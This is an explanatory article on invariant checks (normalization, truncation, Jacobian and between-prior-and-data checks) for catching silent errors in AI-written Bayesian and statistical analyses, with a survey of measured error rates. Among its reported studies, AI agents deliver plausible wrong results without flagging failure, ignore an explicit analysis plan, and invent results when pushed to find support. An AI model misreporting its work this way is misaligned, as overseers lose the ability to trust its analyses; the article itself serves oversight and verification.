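# Invariant checks for catching errors in AI-generated statistical analyses

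## Bayesian analysis and the problem of checking it without a known answer

Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with probability distributions and updates those distributions as data come in. The unknown quantities, or parameters, might be the success rate of a treatment or the speed at which an epidemic spreads. Researchers usually carry out the analysis with a program, which AI assistants increasingly write for them. The program usually runs, but it is harder to tell whether its answer is right, because the researcher seldom knows the answer in advance.

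That person does know some properties of any correct answer. Probabilities over all possible outcomes must sum to one, and an analysis of simulated data must recover the parameter values that generated the data, to within its stated uncertainty. An invariant check tests a property that every correct analysis must have, so it does not require knowing the correct answer. Invariant checks are meant to catch silent errors, which are mistakes that let an analysis run to the end and return plausible but wrong results without a warning.

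*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) studied language models that prepare survey data for analysis. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with a correct dataset exposed the faults, and an ordinary user would not have such a dataset.

### The parts of a Bayesian analysis

An analysis starts from a prior, $p(\theta)$, which is a distribution over the parameter $\theta$ before the data. The likelihood, $p(y \mid \theta)$, gives the probability of the data $y$ for each value of $\theta$. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ after the data:

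$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \int p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)\,d\theta.$$

The denominator $p(y)$ is the normalizing constant. It does not depend on $\theta$ and serves only to make the posterior integrate to one.

Suppose that some procedure has an unknown success rate $\theta$, and that 7 of 10 independent trials succeed. A convenient prior for a rate is the Beta distribution, which has two positive shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, gives its mean as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and its variance as $\alpha\beta/[(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)]$. Take Beta(2,2) as the prior. Its density is $6\theta(1-\theta)$, a low hump with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.22. The rest is arithmetic:

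- The likelihood of 7 successes in 10 is $120\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$.
- Prior times likelihood is $720\,\theta^8(1-\theta)^4$.
- The integral of that product from 0 to 1, the normalizing constant, is $16/143 \approx 0.112$.
- Dividing by it gives $6435\,\theta^8(1-\theta)^4$, which is the density of Beta(9,5).

The posterior mean is $9/14 \approx 0.643$ and the standard deviation is 0.124. The lecture notes *Bayesian statistics II* give a shortcut, which is to add the successes to $\alpha$ and the failures to $\beta$. They also state that the posterior mean falls between the prior mean (here 0.5) and the observed proportion (0.7).

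The posterior predictive distribution averages the likelihood of new data over the posterior, $p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$. For one further trial it gives a success probability of 0.643. For two further trials the probability that both succeed is $\frac{9 \cdot 10}{14 \cdot 15} \approx 0.429$. This is higher than $0.643^2 \approx 0.413$ because $\theta$ is uncertain, so a first success is evidence for a higher rate.

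### Samplers and probabilistic programs

Few models have such a simple exact solution. With dozens of parameters, the integral in the denominator usually has no closed form, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm produces a long sequence of parameter values, called a chain, in which each value is a random step from the one before. The stepping rule makes the chain visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule needs only the ratio of the posterior density at two points, so the normalizing constant cancels. An algorithm that draws values from the posterior is called a sampler, and the average of its draws estimates the posterior mean. In the 7-in-10 example, the average of 4,000 independent draws would land within about 0.004 of the exact posterior mean, 0.643. The University of British Columbia course notes *Bayesian Statistics in Action*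 have students run MCMC on this kind of model, even though it isn't needed there, because the exact answer shows whether it works.

A probabilistic programming language lets the user write down the model and leaves the sampling to a general-purpose algorithm. In Stan, one of the most widely used, the model above takes two lines:

```
theta ~ beta(2, 2);
y ~ binomial(10, theta);
```

Stan turns each such statement into C++ code that computes the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood. It then samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of that function to move all the parameters at once. PyMC and NumPyro do much the same in Python.

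Language models now work on both the statistical model and the sampler. *AutoStan* (2026) describes a command-line coding agent that edits Stan files, runs MCMC, reads the results and decides whether to keep each change. In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) use a language model to turn a plain-language description into a sampler. Their system builds the sampler from ready-made components so that the language model writes less of the difficult sampling code from scratch.

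### Three classes of error, and a case with no program

Misspecification means that the program correctly encodes a model, but the model does not suit the data or the question. The standard example is a Poisson likelihood for counts. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts are often over-dispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than their mean. Suppose the counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. A Poisson model fitted to a large sample will correctly estimate the mean as close to 4, but its interval for the mean will be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. A nominal 95% interval will then contain the true mean only about 74% of the time. The usual remedy is a negative binomial likelihood, which has a separate parameter for the spread. The two programs differ by one token, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration, Not Compilation*,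 a study of probabilistic programs written by language models.

A model can also fit the data reasonably well and estimate the wrong quantity. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) simulate a class in which a treatment adds 10 points to a student's final exam score, and weaker students are more likely to receive it. A simple comparison of treated and untreated students gives an estimated effect of −13.8 points, with a standard error of 1.5. A regression that also adjusts for the midterm score gives 9.7.

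An implementation error is a different kind of fault, in which the program encodes a model other than the intended one. Many come from mixing up conventions. As Stan's guide *Transitioning from BUGS* explains, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 is `normal(1,2)` in Stan. Someone used to writing the variance would type `normal(1,4)` and get a distribution twice as wide as intended. Someone used to BUGS, an older language that takes the inverse of the variance, would type `normal(1,0.25)` and get one eight times too narrow. Stan accepts all three. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) describes the variance mistake as one that small language models can make in PyMC, where `sigma=sigma**2` passes a variance to an argument that expects a standard deviation, and warns that it often inflates uncertainty. The mistake can also be hard to notice. If the program estimates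 `sigma` from plentiful data whose true standard deviation is 4, the estimate will settle near 2, since 2 squared is 4. The predictions will look fine, but the reported noise level will be half the true value.

Stan's guide gives another example, a model that contains both `y ~ normal(0,1);` and `y ~ normal(2,3);`. Stan multiplies the two densities, though a reader might expect the later line to replace the earlier one. If `y` is a parameter and nothing else in the model bears on it, the result is a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.95.

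An inference error occurs when the program encodes the intended model but the algorithm does not return its posterior, typically because a chain has not mixed, meaning that it has not moved freely over the whole distribution. Hierarchical models are a common source of these errors. In these models each group has its own effect, and the line `theta ~ normal(mu, tau)` specifies that the effects scatter around a common mean `mu` with spread `tau`. When `tau` is small, the effects are confined to a narrow region, where steps that suit the wide part of the distribution are far too large. Rewriting the line as `theta = mu + tau * z`, with `z ~ normal(0, 1)`, leaves the model unchanged and often makes it much easier to sample.

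Sampler diagnostics can reveal some of these problems. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when they agree. Hamiltonian samplers also count divergences, which are steps where the numerical calculation broke down. For the harder version of the hierarchical program, Xu and colleagues report an $\hat R$ of 1.15 and 104 divergences, above their limits of 1.05 and 15. (They classify this case as misspecification, although the program encodes the right model.) The mean alone could have looked plausible. For example, if two chains on the 7-in-10 example were stuck, one near 0.5 and the other near 0.8, they would average 0.65.

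The classes are hard to tell apart in practice. Gelman and colleagues observe that modelling and computational problems occur together with real data, and a bad fit may come from either. They also pass on a rule of thumb that computational trouble often points to a problem in the model. Clean diagnostics, however, don't show that the model is right, because a program can sample perfectly from the wrong model. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) adds that a model with reliable inference may still fail to solve the scientific problem.

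Asked about the procedure with 7 successes in 10, an assistant may reply in prose that the next trial has a 64% chance of success, that there is a 43% chance that the next two both succeed, and that there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does. There is then no code to inspect or chain to diagnose, but the numbers still have to be consistent with the rules of probability. If each of the two trials has a 64% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.43 = 0.85, not 0.90, so the three figures cannot all be right.

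### The oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, but note that it is unattainable in all but trivial cases. The Beta(2,2) example is one of these trivial cases.

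For statistical programs, the problem is more basic than a missing specification. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* that people fit a model because they have no formula for the answer. Without a known answer to compare against, mistakes can go unnoticed. The paper describes the symptom as a "quietly wrong posterior with a plausible mean", with no crash. Its own opening example, a short PyMC version of a dilution experiment that Ronald Fisher analysed in 1922, turns out to have a small bug in how its prior carries over to the probability scale.

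Most automated pipelines instead use an execution test, which checks only that the program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers of the right shape. Barr and colleagues would class this as an implicit oracle, one that detects obvious faults such as crashes. For example, three programs for the 7-in-10 data could all pass this test even though only the first is correct. The first samples Beta(9,5). The second swaps successes and failures and samples Beta(5,9), with mean 0.357. The third is missing its likelihood line and samples the prior, Beta(2,2). All three pass because each returns 4,000 finite numbers between 0 and 1.

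Xu and colleagues state as a proposition that the verdict of an execution test depends only on whether the program compiled, whether it ran, whether its output was finite and whether the output had the right shape. None of these four facts depends on the distribution that the program encodes or on the process that produced the data. Two programs that agree on all four therefore get the same verdict, however different their posteriors. The proposition follows directly from the definition of an execution test, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't apply to a unit test that compares the output with a known posterior, but such a test requires knowing the posterior.

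Execution tests catch ordinary coding mistakes. When Jarma and colleagues applied standard automatic code changes to working models, most of the altered programs crashed. The statistical faults above don't stop a program from running, so execution tests miss them.

### Why a failure weighs more than a pass

An invariant check is a partial oracle. It tests for a property that every correct analysis has, so an analysis that fails the check is incorrect. Passing doesn't prove that an analysis is correct, because a wrong one may also have the property. In the terms used by Barr and colleagues, the check is complete because it accepts every correct analysis, but it is not sound, because it also accepts some incorrect ones.

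In the running example, an overseer can check that the posterior mean lies between the prior mean, 0.5, and the observed proportion, 0.7. The program with the swapped counts returns 0.357, so the overseer can reject it without working out the correct value, 0.643. If the assistant had instead typed `beta(1, 1)` for the prior in place of `beta(2, 2)`, the posterior would be Beta(8,4), with mean 0.667. This is inside the range, so the program would pass the check despite being wrong.

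Passing a check still lowers the probability that a program is faulty, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much. Xu and colleagues found that 15% to 47% of the runnable programs that language models wrote from scratch were misspecified, depending on the language model. Suppose 30% of programs are faulty, and a check flags 60% of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. The probability of a fault then drops from 30% to about 15% if the program passes and rises to 100% if it fails. An execution test leaves the probability at 30%, because all of these programs run.

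A failed check proves that an analysis is wrong only if two conditions hold. First, every correct analysis of the model must have the property being checked. The in-between rule does not hold for all priors. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on a success rate of 0.1 and half on 0.9. Seven successes in ten then favour 0.9 by 6,561 to 1, and the correct posterior mean is about 0.9, well above both the prior mean of 0.5 and the observed rate of 0.7. Second, chance must not be able to produce the failure. Many checks rely on simulation, and a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. If the imaginary check also flagged 2% of sound programs, the probability that a failing program had a fault would be 93%.

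Gelman and colleagues draw the same contrast for a model fitted to fake data that the model itself generated. Good performance on the fake data does not guarantee sensible results on real data, but if the model performs badly on the fake data, they call it "hopeless" to expect reasonable inference from real data.

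## How often language models make silent statistical errors

Estimates of how often language models make silent errors range from a few percent to most of the analyses that run. Part of this range comes from differences between models and tasks, and the rest from researchers defining errors differently and dividing the error count by different totals.

### Bayesian programs written from scratch

The most direct evidence on Bayesian programs comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They gave nine language models short descriptions of modelling tasks, with no hint about the right distribution. Each model had to write 45 programs, five for each of nine families of task. Xu and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so for each task they had a reference program known to be correct to compare against.

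They judged each program by fitting it and measuring the average log density it gave to held-out data. Their threshold lets a program fall 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) per observation below the reference. If the over-dispersed counts described earlier, with mean 4 and variance 12, follow a negative binomial distribution, a Poisson program falls short by about 0.40 nats and fails. But milder misspecification can pass. If the variance were only 6, the shortfall would be well under 0.15 nats, even though the program's nominal 95% interval for the mean would contain the true mean only about 89% of the time.

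| Language model | Misspecified share of running programs | Share of all programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 27% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 27% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 80% |

The percentages come from small samples. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they correspond to 6 misspecified programs out of 40 that ran, and for GPT-4o-mini, to 17 out of 36. If the programs were independent, the 95% intervals for the misspecified share would be roughly 7% to 29% and 32% to 63%. The real uncertainty is larger because a model may repeat one mistake in all five instances of a family. Four of the run rates (74%, 79%, 86% and 88%) are impossible with exactly 45 programs, so some models probably had fewer programs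 scored.

The most common faults were wrong likelihoods, missing over-dispersion and bad parameterization. Bad parameterization causes inference errors, so the share counted as misspecified probably includes some errors of that kind. Mistakes in the sampling algorithm are rare because the programming language supplies it. The language did not supply it in the AI4BayesCode study, where 28 of 80 samplers passed validation.

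### Whether a standard first draft is an error

The models apparently wrote these programs without seeing the data. In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, the first request to the model contains only the task description, and the model receives information about the data later, through feedback on its draft. Xu and colleagues also define "code-invisible" faults, in which the program is a standard implementation of the description but is wrong for the particular data. For example, a model given only the task of predicting counts cannot detect that the counts are over-dispersed.

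It is debatable whether such a draft is an error. A statistician who had to write a model for counts without seeing the data might well start with a Poisson likelihood and check the fit afterwards. The program is a reasonable response to the description, but it is wrong as a finished analysis because its intervals are too narrow, and anyone who trusts it because it ran without errors will report them.

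The 15% to 47% range is therefore best read as the share of unchecked first drafts in these nine task families that would mislead a reader. It doesn't measure how often a model would choose badly after plotting the data. The same models would also have had lower error rates on tasks with better-behaved data.

### Errors in wider data analysis

Agents that work directly with data files make silent errors too. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent attempted 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. Those 405 runs make up 70% of the zero-scoring runs, 38% of all tasks, and 42% of the runs that delivered a result. These figures may be too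 low, since the audit skipped runs that earned partial credit.

In one task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without matching them by rank, which paired each row of one with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. The most common fault was the wrong scope or selection of data, found in 17.6% of delivered results, followed by wrong transformations, such as faulty joins, at 12.4%. Yan and colleagues classified the errors themselves while comparing DS-STAR with their own system. Their system also made silent errors, on 289 of the 1,054 tasks.

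A clinical study, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), examined one analysis in much more detail. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse the data behind a published study of eye disease, without access to the original code. In 9 of the 27 runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another 9 it wrote and carried out its own statistical plan, and in the last 9 it followed a detailed plan from the researchers. Of the 18 analysis runs, 17 finished. The researchers compared the results with those of the original study and read the code by hand where the numbers differed.

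The errors varied in seriousness. In six of the nine runs with a self-written plan, the model used a strict inequality at a cutoff and so analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the original study's 5,978. This barely changed the estimated median times to each outcome. The researchers' plan fixed the cutoff problem, but in several runs the model included the number of injections in a regression, even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why. The regression estimated a hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster patients reached good vision if they started with better vision. The original value was 1.43, but four of the eight finished runs gave values between 1.22 and 1.26.

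Two of the 17 written summaries contained clinically meaningful errors. One reported that patients with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, which reverses the original finding. Later diagnostics showed that several variables in the original analysis violated an assumption of its regression model, and the original code did not account for the grouping of eyes within patients. The language model's runs repeated both problems, so a run could match the original analysis and still be flawed.

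*Agentic coding without the cloud* tested models against a firmer standard, a dataset that experienced researchers had built and independently reviewed. Eight open-weight models, small enough to run on personal computers, had to prepare 102 variables from a British cohort study. Each variable had to agree closely enough with the reference dataset; a categorical variable, for example, had to match in at least 95% of its cells. One model produced nothing valid. Among the variables that the other seven produced, the share that failed this test ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 45% for Ministral 3 14B. Many of the mismatches were only in how missing values were coded, and excluding missing values lowered Gemma's share to about 6%.

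Missing-value codes can still change a conclusion. Ministral labelled some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, and the later analysis treated them as real incomes. In a regression of income at age 32 on being in paid work at age 19, the coefficient changed from −£38.64 to £10.60, and the 95% interval, originally −£64 to −£12, now included zero. Gemma's data gave the correct coefficients in all six regressions tested. The reversed sign comes from the weakest model, in an illustration of how errors spread, so it can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen.

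The failure rate in *CausalVerify* (2026) depends heavily on the scoring. Zhang, Parra and colleagues asked seven models to estimate causal effects in 100 simulated datasets. Of the 426 programs that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed to come within 50% of the benchmark's own estimate. The scorer found no estimate for 26 of these, which an overseer would probably notice, and the other 40 (9.4% of the programs that ran) returned a wrong number. A stricter tolerance of 10% raises the total failure rate from 15.5% to 27.2%. The team also changed the scoring after collecting most of the outputs, and the two earlier versions gave total failure rates of 56.1% and 33.1%.

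Failure rates also varied widely around the average from model to model. Kimi accounted for 35 of the 66 failures, from only 45 programs that ran, whereas 2% of Claude Sonnet's running programs failed.

Some evaluations report only overall accuracy. In *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) tested models on 35 tasks with American census survey data and compared the answers with validated estimates. Models that could run code answered 75% to 92% of the descriptive questions correctly. They failed on the other 8% to 25%, but some of those failures may have been visible, so the silent-error rate could be lower. GPT-5.1 got every causal question right but not every descriptive one.

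### When repeated analyses disagree

Repeated runs of the same analysis often disagree even when no single run contains a clear mistake, so an overseer without a reference answer can't rely on disagreement alone to identify errors. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt and settings. The slope of the final regression varied in size and sign. Runs differed even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness.

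Much of the variation came from data preparation, such as how a program sorted tied dates or whether it kept records with no organization name. Most runs showed no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. Cui and Alexander don't call the differing results wrong, because the instructions didn't specify such details.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund, and they traced the agents' disagreement to particular choices. For the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and measuring it in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Both measures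 are legitimate, and they diverge when the fund's price changes. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged.

AI-generated analyses of the same question can disagree even after an auditor removes the faulty ones. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) examined 4,946 analyses by four models. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those whose instructions strongly encouraged a search for supportive results. Among the runs that passed, estimates for one question about television news and political views still ranged from negative to positive. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts and may have missed errors, but Bertran and colleagues linked much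 of the remaining spread to ordinary choices, such as which variables to adjust for.

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. The six clinical runs with the faulty cutoff all arrived at 5,794 eyes. In an early test for *CausalVerify*, models from two companies both estimated 5.075 when the correct figure was 1.428. Rerunning an analysis shows how sensitive the result is to choices the instructions leave open, but it can't reveal a mistake that every run shares.

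A choice in an analysis can be treated as an error, rather than a defensible choice, if it contradicts something already fixed, such as the instructions, the data documentation or the analysis's own plan. Including the injection count was an error because the plan ruled it out, while measuring volume in shares was defensible because it contradicted none of these. Some of the clinical runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter on the eye chart, where the original study reported 1.43 per five letters. The two are nearly equivalent, since 1.075 to the fifth power is 1.44, but a simple comparison of the numbers would count them as a mismatch.

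Other cases are harder to classify. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether higher-quality blades pass inspection at least 3% more often. Its code ran cleanly and gave a p-value of 0.006, but it used a different version of the test from the one used to produce the benchmark's answer. Whether that is an error depends on how precisely the question specified the test.

Agreement with a published result is a poor measure of error for the same reason. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies five times each. For the 169 studies with a usable estimate, the model reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases, but its average effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. On the 82 studies that human analysts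 had also reanalysed, the humans met the same tolerance in 28% of cases and the model in 40%. The human analysts may have deliberately taken their own approach, so this doesn't show that the model is more accurate, but it does mean that a failure to match the original can't by itself count as a mistake.

Invariant checks avoid this difficulty. For example, pairing two top-five rankings by rank must give five rows, whatever other choices the analyst makes.

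### Newer models

Most of these figures come from models released before the middle of 2026. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested a later one, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The model answered each question three times under each of four conditions. When it had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer (65%). Adding a description of the dataset's codes reduced this to 23 of 69 (33%).

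Allowing up to three attempts lowered the rate further, to between 21% and 23%. In one version the model received error messages between attempts, and in the other it got the same request again. Both versions produced 69 exact answers out of 90. Neither could correct silent errors, because the model tried again only after a visible failure.

Necula required the right units and layout as well as the right numbers, and mistakes in units or layout accounted for 15 of the 21 silent errors in the version with error messages. The instructions in an earlier run of the experiment did not explain how to label units and rankings, and that omission alone lowered the share of exact answers in the same version by 23.4 percentage points.

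*Argo-Bench* (2026) covers still newer models on large business-data tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, and GPT-6 Astra led in forecasting. These scores measure success on the tasks and can't be converted into a rate of silent errors. They do show that settings matter, since Opus scored 17 points higher at medium reasoning effort than at low. Necula switched reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 5, so that model might make fewer errors in normal use.

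The older percentages are thus a weak guide to what a current model will do, but some of the causes are likely to persist. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, newer models did not consistently write better first drafts. GPT-5.1 had almost the same share of misspecified drafts as GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher share than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the samples are too small to draw much from that difference. The lack of consistent improvement is unsurprising if the models wrote without seeing the data, because even a more capable model can't detect over-dispersion in counts it hasn't seen. Mistakes such as ignoring an explicit instruction will probably become rarer as models improve, but errors that come from missing information about the data or the question will probably decline more slowly unless the model can inspect the data or get clarification from the user.

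## Normalization checks on densities and code

A normalization check needs neither data nor a sampler. The overseer holds the parameters fixed, sums the density computed by the AI-written code over every possible outcome, and checks that the total is one. The sum must be over outcomes, not parameters. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the likelihood $120\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$ correctly integrates to 1/11 over $\theta$, while the binomial probabilities of all eleven possible counts, 0 to 10, must sum to one at any given $\theta$.

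Software libraries run this check on their own distributions. A test in PETSc, a library for scientific computing, requires each density to integrate to one almost to machine precision, and Python's SciPy allows an error of about $10^{-7}$. Built-in distributions are therefore seldom wrong. The check is more useful where an assistant has written its own density, truncated a distribution, or put a distribution on a transformed parameter.

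Bayesian quality control seems to make little use of normalization checks. Jarma and colleagues drew 17 properties from a popular textbook, none of which tests normalization. Zou and colleagues have 26 checks on the code of AI-written samplers, including one for transformed parameters, but none integrates a density.

### Running the test

For a single continuous outcome, the usual tool is quadrature, which evaluates the density at many points and adds up the weighted values. Stan's *Computing One Dimensional Integrals* describes two routines for this. One suits smooth densities whose mass lies away from the endpoints, and the other handles densities that rise sharply at an endpoint, as a Beta distribution does when its shape parameters are small. Their default relative tolerance is about $10^{-8}$. The test belongs in the generated quantities block, which Stan runs after each draw, because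 a routine that misses the tolerance there returns "not a number", and the overseer can see the failure. In the model block, the same failure makes Stan reject the parameter values being tried, so the sampler avoids them.

For discrete outcomes, the overseer sums the probabilities over enough values to cover nearly all of the distribution. For a Poisson distribution with mean 4, the counts from 0 to 20 leave out only about two billionths of the probability. With a mean of 40, the same range gives a total of 0.0004, so correct code would appear to fail.

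When there are too many dimensions for quadrature, importance sampling can estimate the integral. The overseer draws points from a known distribution $q$, called the proposal, and averages the ratio of the code's function $f$ to $q$:

$$\int f(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

If the code computes $e^{-x^2/2}$ without the factor $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ of the standard normal density, the average will settle near 2.507. The proposal must be positive wherever $f$ is, and its tails should not be too thin. For a standard normal density, a normal proposal with a standard deviation of 0.7 gives ratios with infinite variance, so the average may look stable and still be wrong. The R package paper *bridgesampling* also warns about infinite variance.

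Testing one parameter value isn't enough, whichever method the overseer uses, because some faults barely show at convenient values. Integrating over part of the range also helps. PETSc's test, for example, compares partial integrals with the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of falling below each point.

### Which missing factors matter

Code can fail the check and still produce the right posterior. Any factor that doesn't depend on the parameters, even one that depends on the data, cancels during MCMC, as the normalizing constant does. For instance, omitting the binomial coefficient, which is 120 in the running example, doesn't change the posterior for $\theta$. But omitting a factor that depends on the parameters makes the posterior wrong.

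Omitting a constant factor from a density can be harmless when sampling from one model but cause errors when comparing models. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, $p(y)$, and measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other. It will be distorted if the code for one model keeps a constant that the code for the other drops. Gronau (2025) notes in *Hierarchical Normal Example (Stan)* that Stan's `~` notation drops constants that don't affect sampling, so computing Bayes factors requires the longer form `target += normal_lpdf(...)`.

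Gronau's example has 20 observations with a known variance of 1 and gives a Bayes factor of 1.30 in favour of a group mean of zero, which is hardly any evidence. If only the zero-mean model used `~` for its data, its likelihood would omit a factor of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for each observation, and the Bayes factor would rise to about 125 million.

An overseer can remove most of the ambiguity by asking the assistant for a version of the code that keeps every factor. If the total probability then differs from one by more than numerical error, that version contains a mistake.

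### Data with a cutoff

Truncation means that values beyond some limit never enter the dataset. Stata's *Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016) gives the example of a net that lets small fish escape. Suppose that an instrument discards every reading below 0, and the assistant codes the remaining readings as an ordinary normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. Only positive readings are possible, so the overseer integrates from 0 upwards:

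| Mean $\mu$ | Integral of the coded density above 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.159 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 |

The integral is $\Phi(\mu)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\mu$. The correct density divides by it. With $n$ readings, the faulty program multiplies the correct posterior by $\Phi(\mu)^n$, which favours large means. For 20 readings, it overstates the support for $\mu = 1$ relative to $\mu = 0$ by a factor of $(0.841/0.5)^{20}$, or about 33,000.

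More data won't correct the program's estimate. If the true mean is 0, the estimate will approach 0.80, the average of the surviving readings. If the program also estimates the standard deviation, that will approach about 0.60 instead of 1. The choice of test values matters because at a mean of 5 (the last row of the table), almost no readings fall below the cutoff, so the faulty code nearly passes.

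The overseer must know how the data were collected to set the limits of integration. The ordinary normal density integrates to exactly one over the whole line, so with those limits the check misses the fault. The overseer must also know whether the instrument discards low readings or censors them, meaning that it records them as "below 0". With censoring, "below 0" is a possible outcome, so its probability belongs in the total. At a mean of 0, the censored outcome contributes 0.5 and the rest contribute 0.5, for a total of one.

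Stan's *Truncated or Censored Data* makes the correction by adding a suffix to the distribution, which here would give `y ~ normal(mu, 1) T[0, ];`. According to SAS's *The MCMC Procedure*, the procedure makes this correction automatically for its built-in truncated distributions but not for densities that users write themselves.

Even published examples can contain normalization errors. The sample program in *Computing One Dimensional Integrals* fits a truncated normal to $N$ observations, but it subtracts the logarithm of the normalizing constant once instead of $N$ times. The joint density is correctly normalized for one observation, but for two observations with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a cutoff at 0, it integrates to 0.5. A test with only one observation would miss the mistake, so it is worth integrating over two.

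### A distribution on a transformed parameter

Analysts often want to put a prior on the logarithm of a standard deviation $\sigma$, since $\sigma$ must be positive. An assistant might declare `sigma` as the parameter and write `log(sigma) ~ normal(0, 1);`. Stan accepts the line, but Stan's *Sampling statements* warns that it doesn't give `sigma` a lognormal distribution. The logarithm stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so the density on $\sigma$ must be multiplied by a factor that accounts for this change in scale. This factor, the Jacobian, is the derivative of $\log\sigma$, which is $1/\sigma$.

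Without the Jacobian, the code's density for $\sigma$ is $\varphi(\log\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Substituting $u = \log\sigma$, so that $d\sigma = e^u\,du$, gives

$$\int_0^\infty \varphi(\log\sigma)\,d\sigma = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(u)\,e^{u}\,du = e^{1/2} \approx 1.649.$$

The function $\varphi(u)\,e^u$ is a normal density with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, multiplied by $e^{1/2}$. The program therefore gives $\log\sigma$ a prior mean of 1 instead of 0, which moves the prior median of $\sigma$ from 1 to $e \approx 2.718$. Adding `target += -log(sigma);` corrects the error.

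Integrating a prior over its own parameter gives a single number, so a total of 1.649 could also come from a harmless constant factor. A partial integral up to $\sigma = 1$ rules that out. Half of the intended prior lies below this point, but only 16% of the faulty version's total does, and a constant factor could not change that share.

The result also depends on the variable of integration, because the same faulty function integrates to exactly one over $\log\sigma$. Integrating over $\log\sigma$ would be the right test if the program had declared `log_sigma` as its parameter and computed `sigma` from it, in which case it would need no Jacobian. Stan's *Reparameterization and Change of Variables* states that a program needs no adjustment if it samples a parameter and then transforms it, but does need one if it puts a distribution on the transformed parameter. If the transformed quantity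 is data, the program can omit the Jacobian factor because it is constant.

This error does less damage than truncation when data are plentiful, because it multiplies the posterior by $\sigma$ only once, regardless of sample size. It matters most for parameters that the data constrain weakly, such as the spread between groups when there are few groups.

### Summing the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood $p(y)$ is the probability a Bayesian model assigns to dataset $y$ before any data are observed. These probabilities must also sum to one over all possible datasets, so summing them tests the prior, the likelihood and the integration together.

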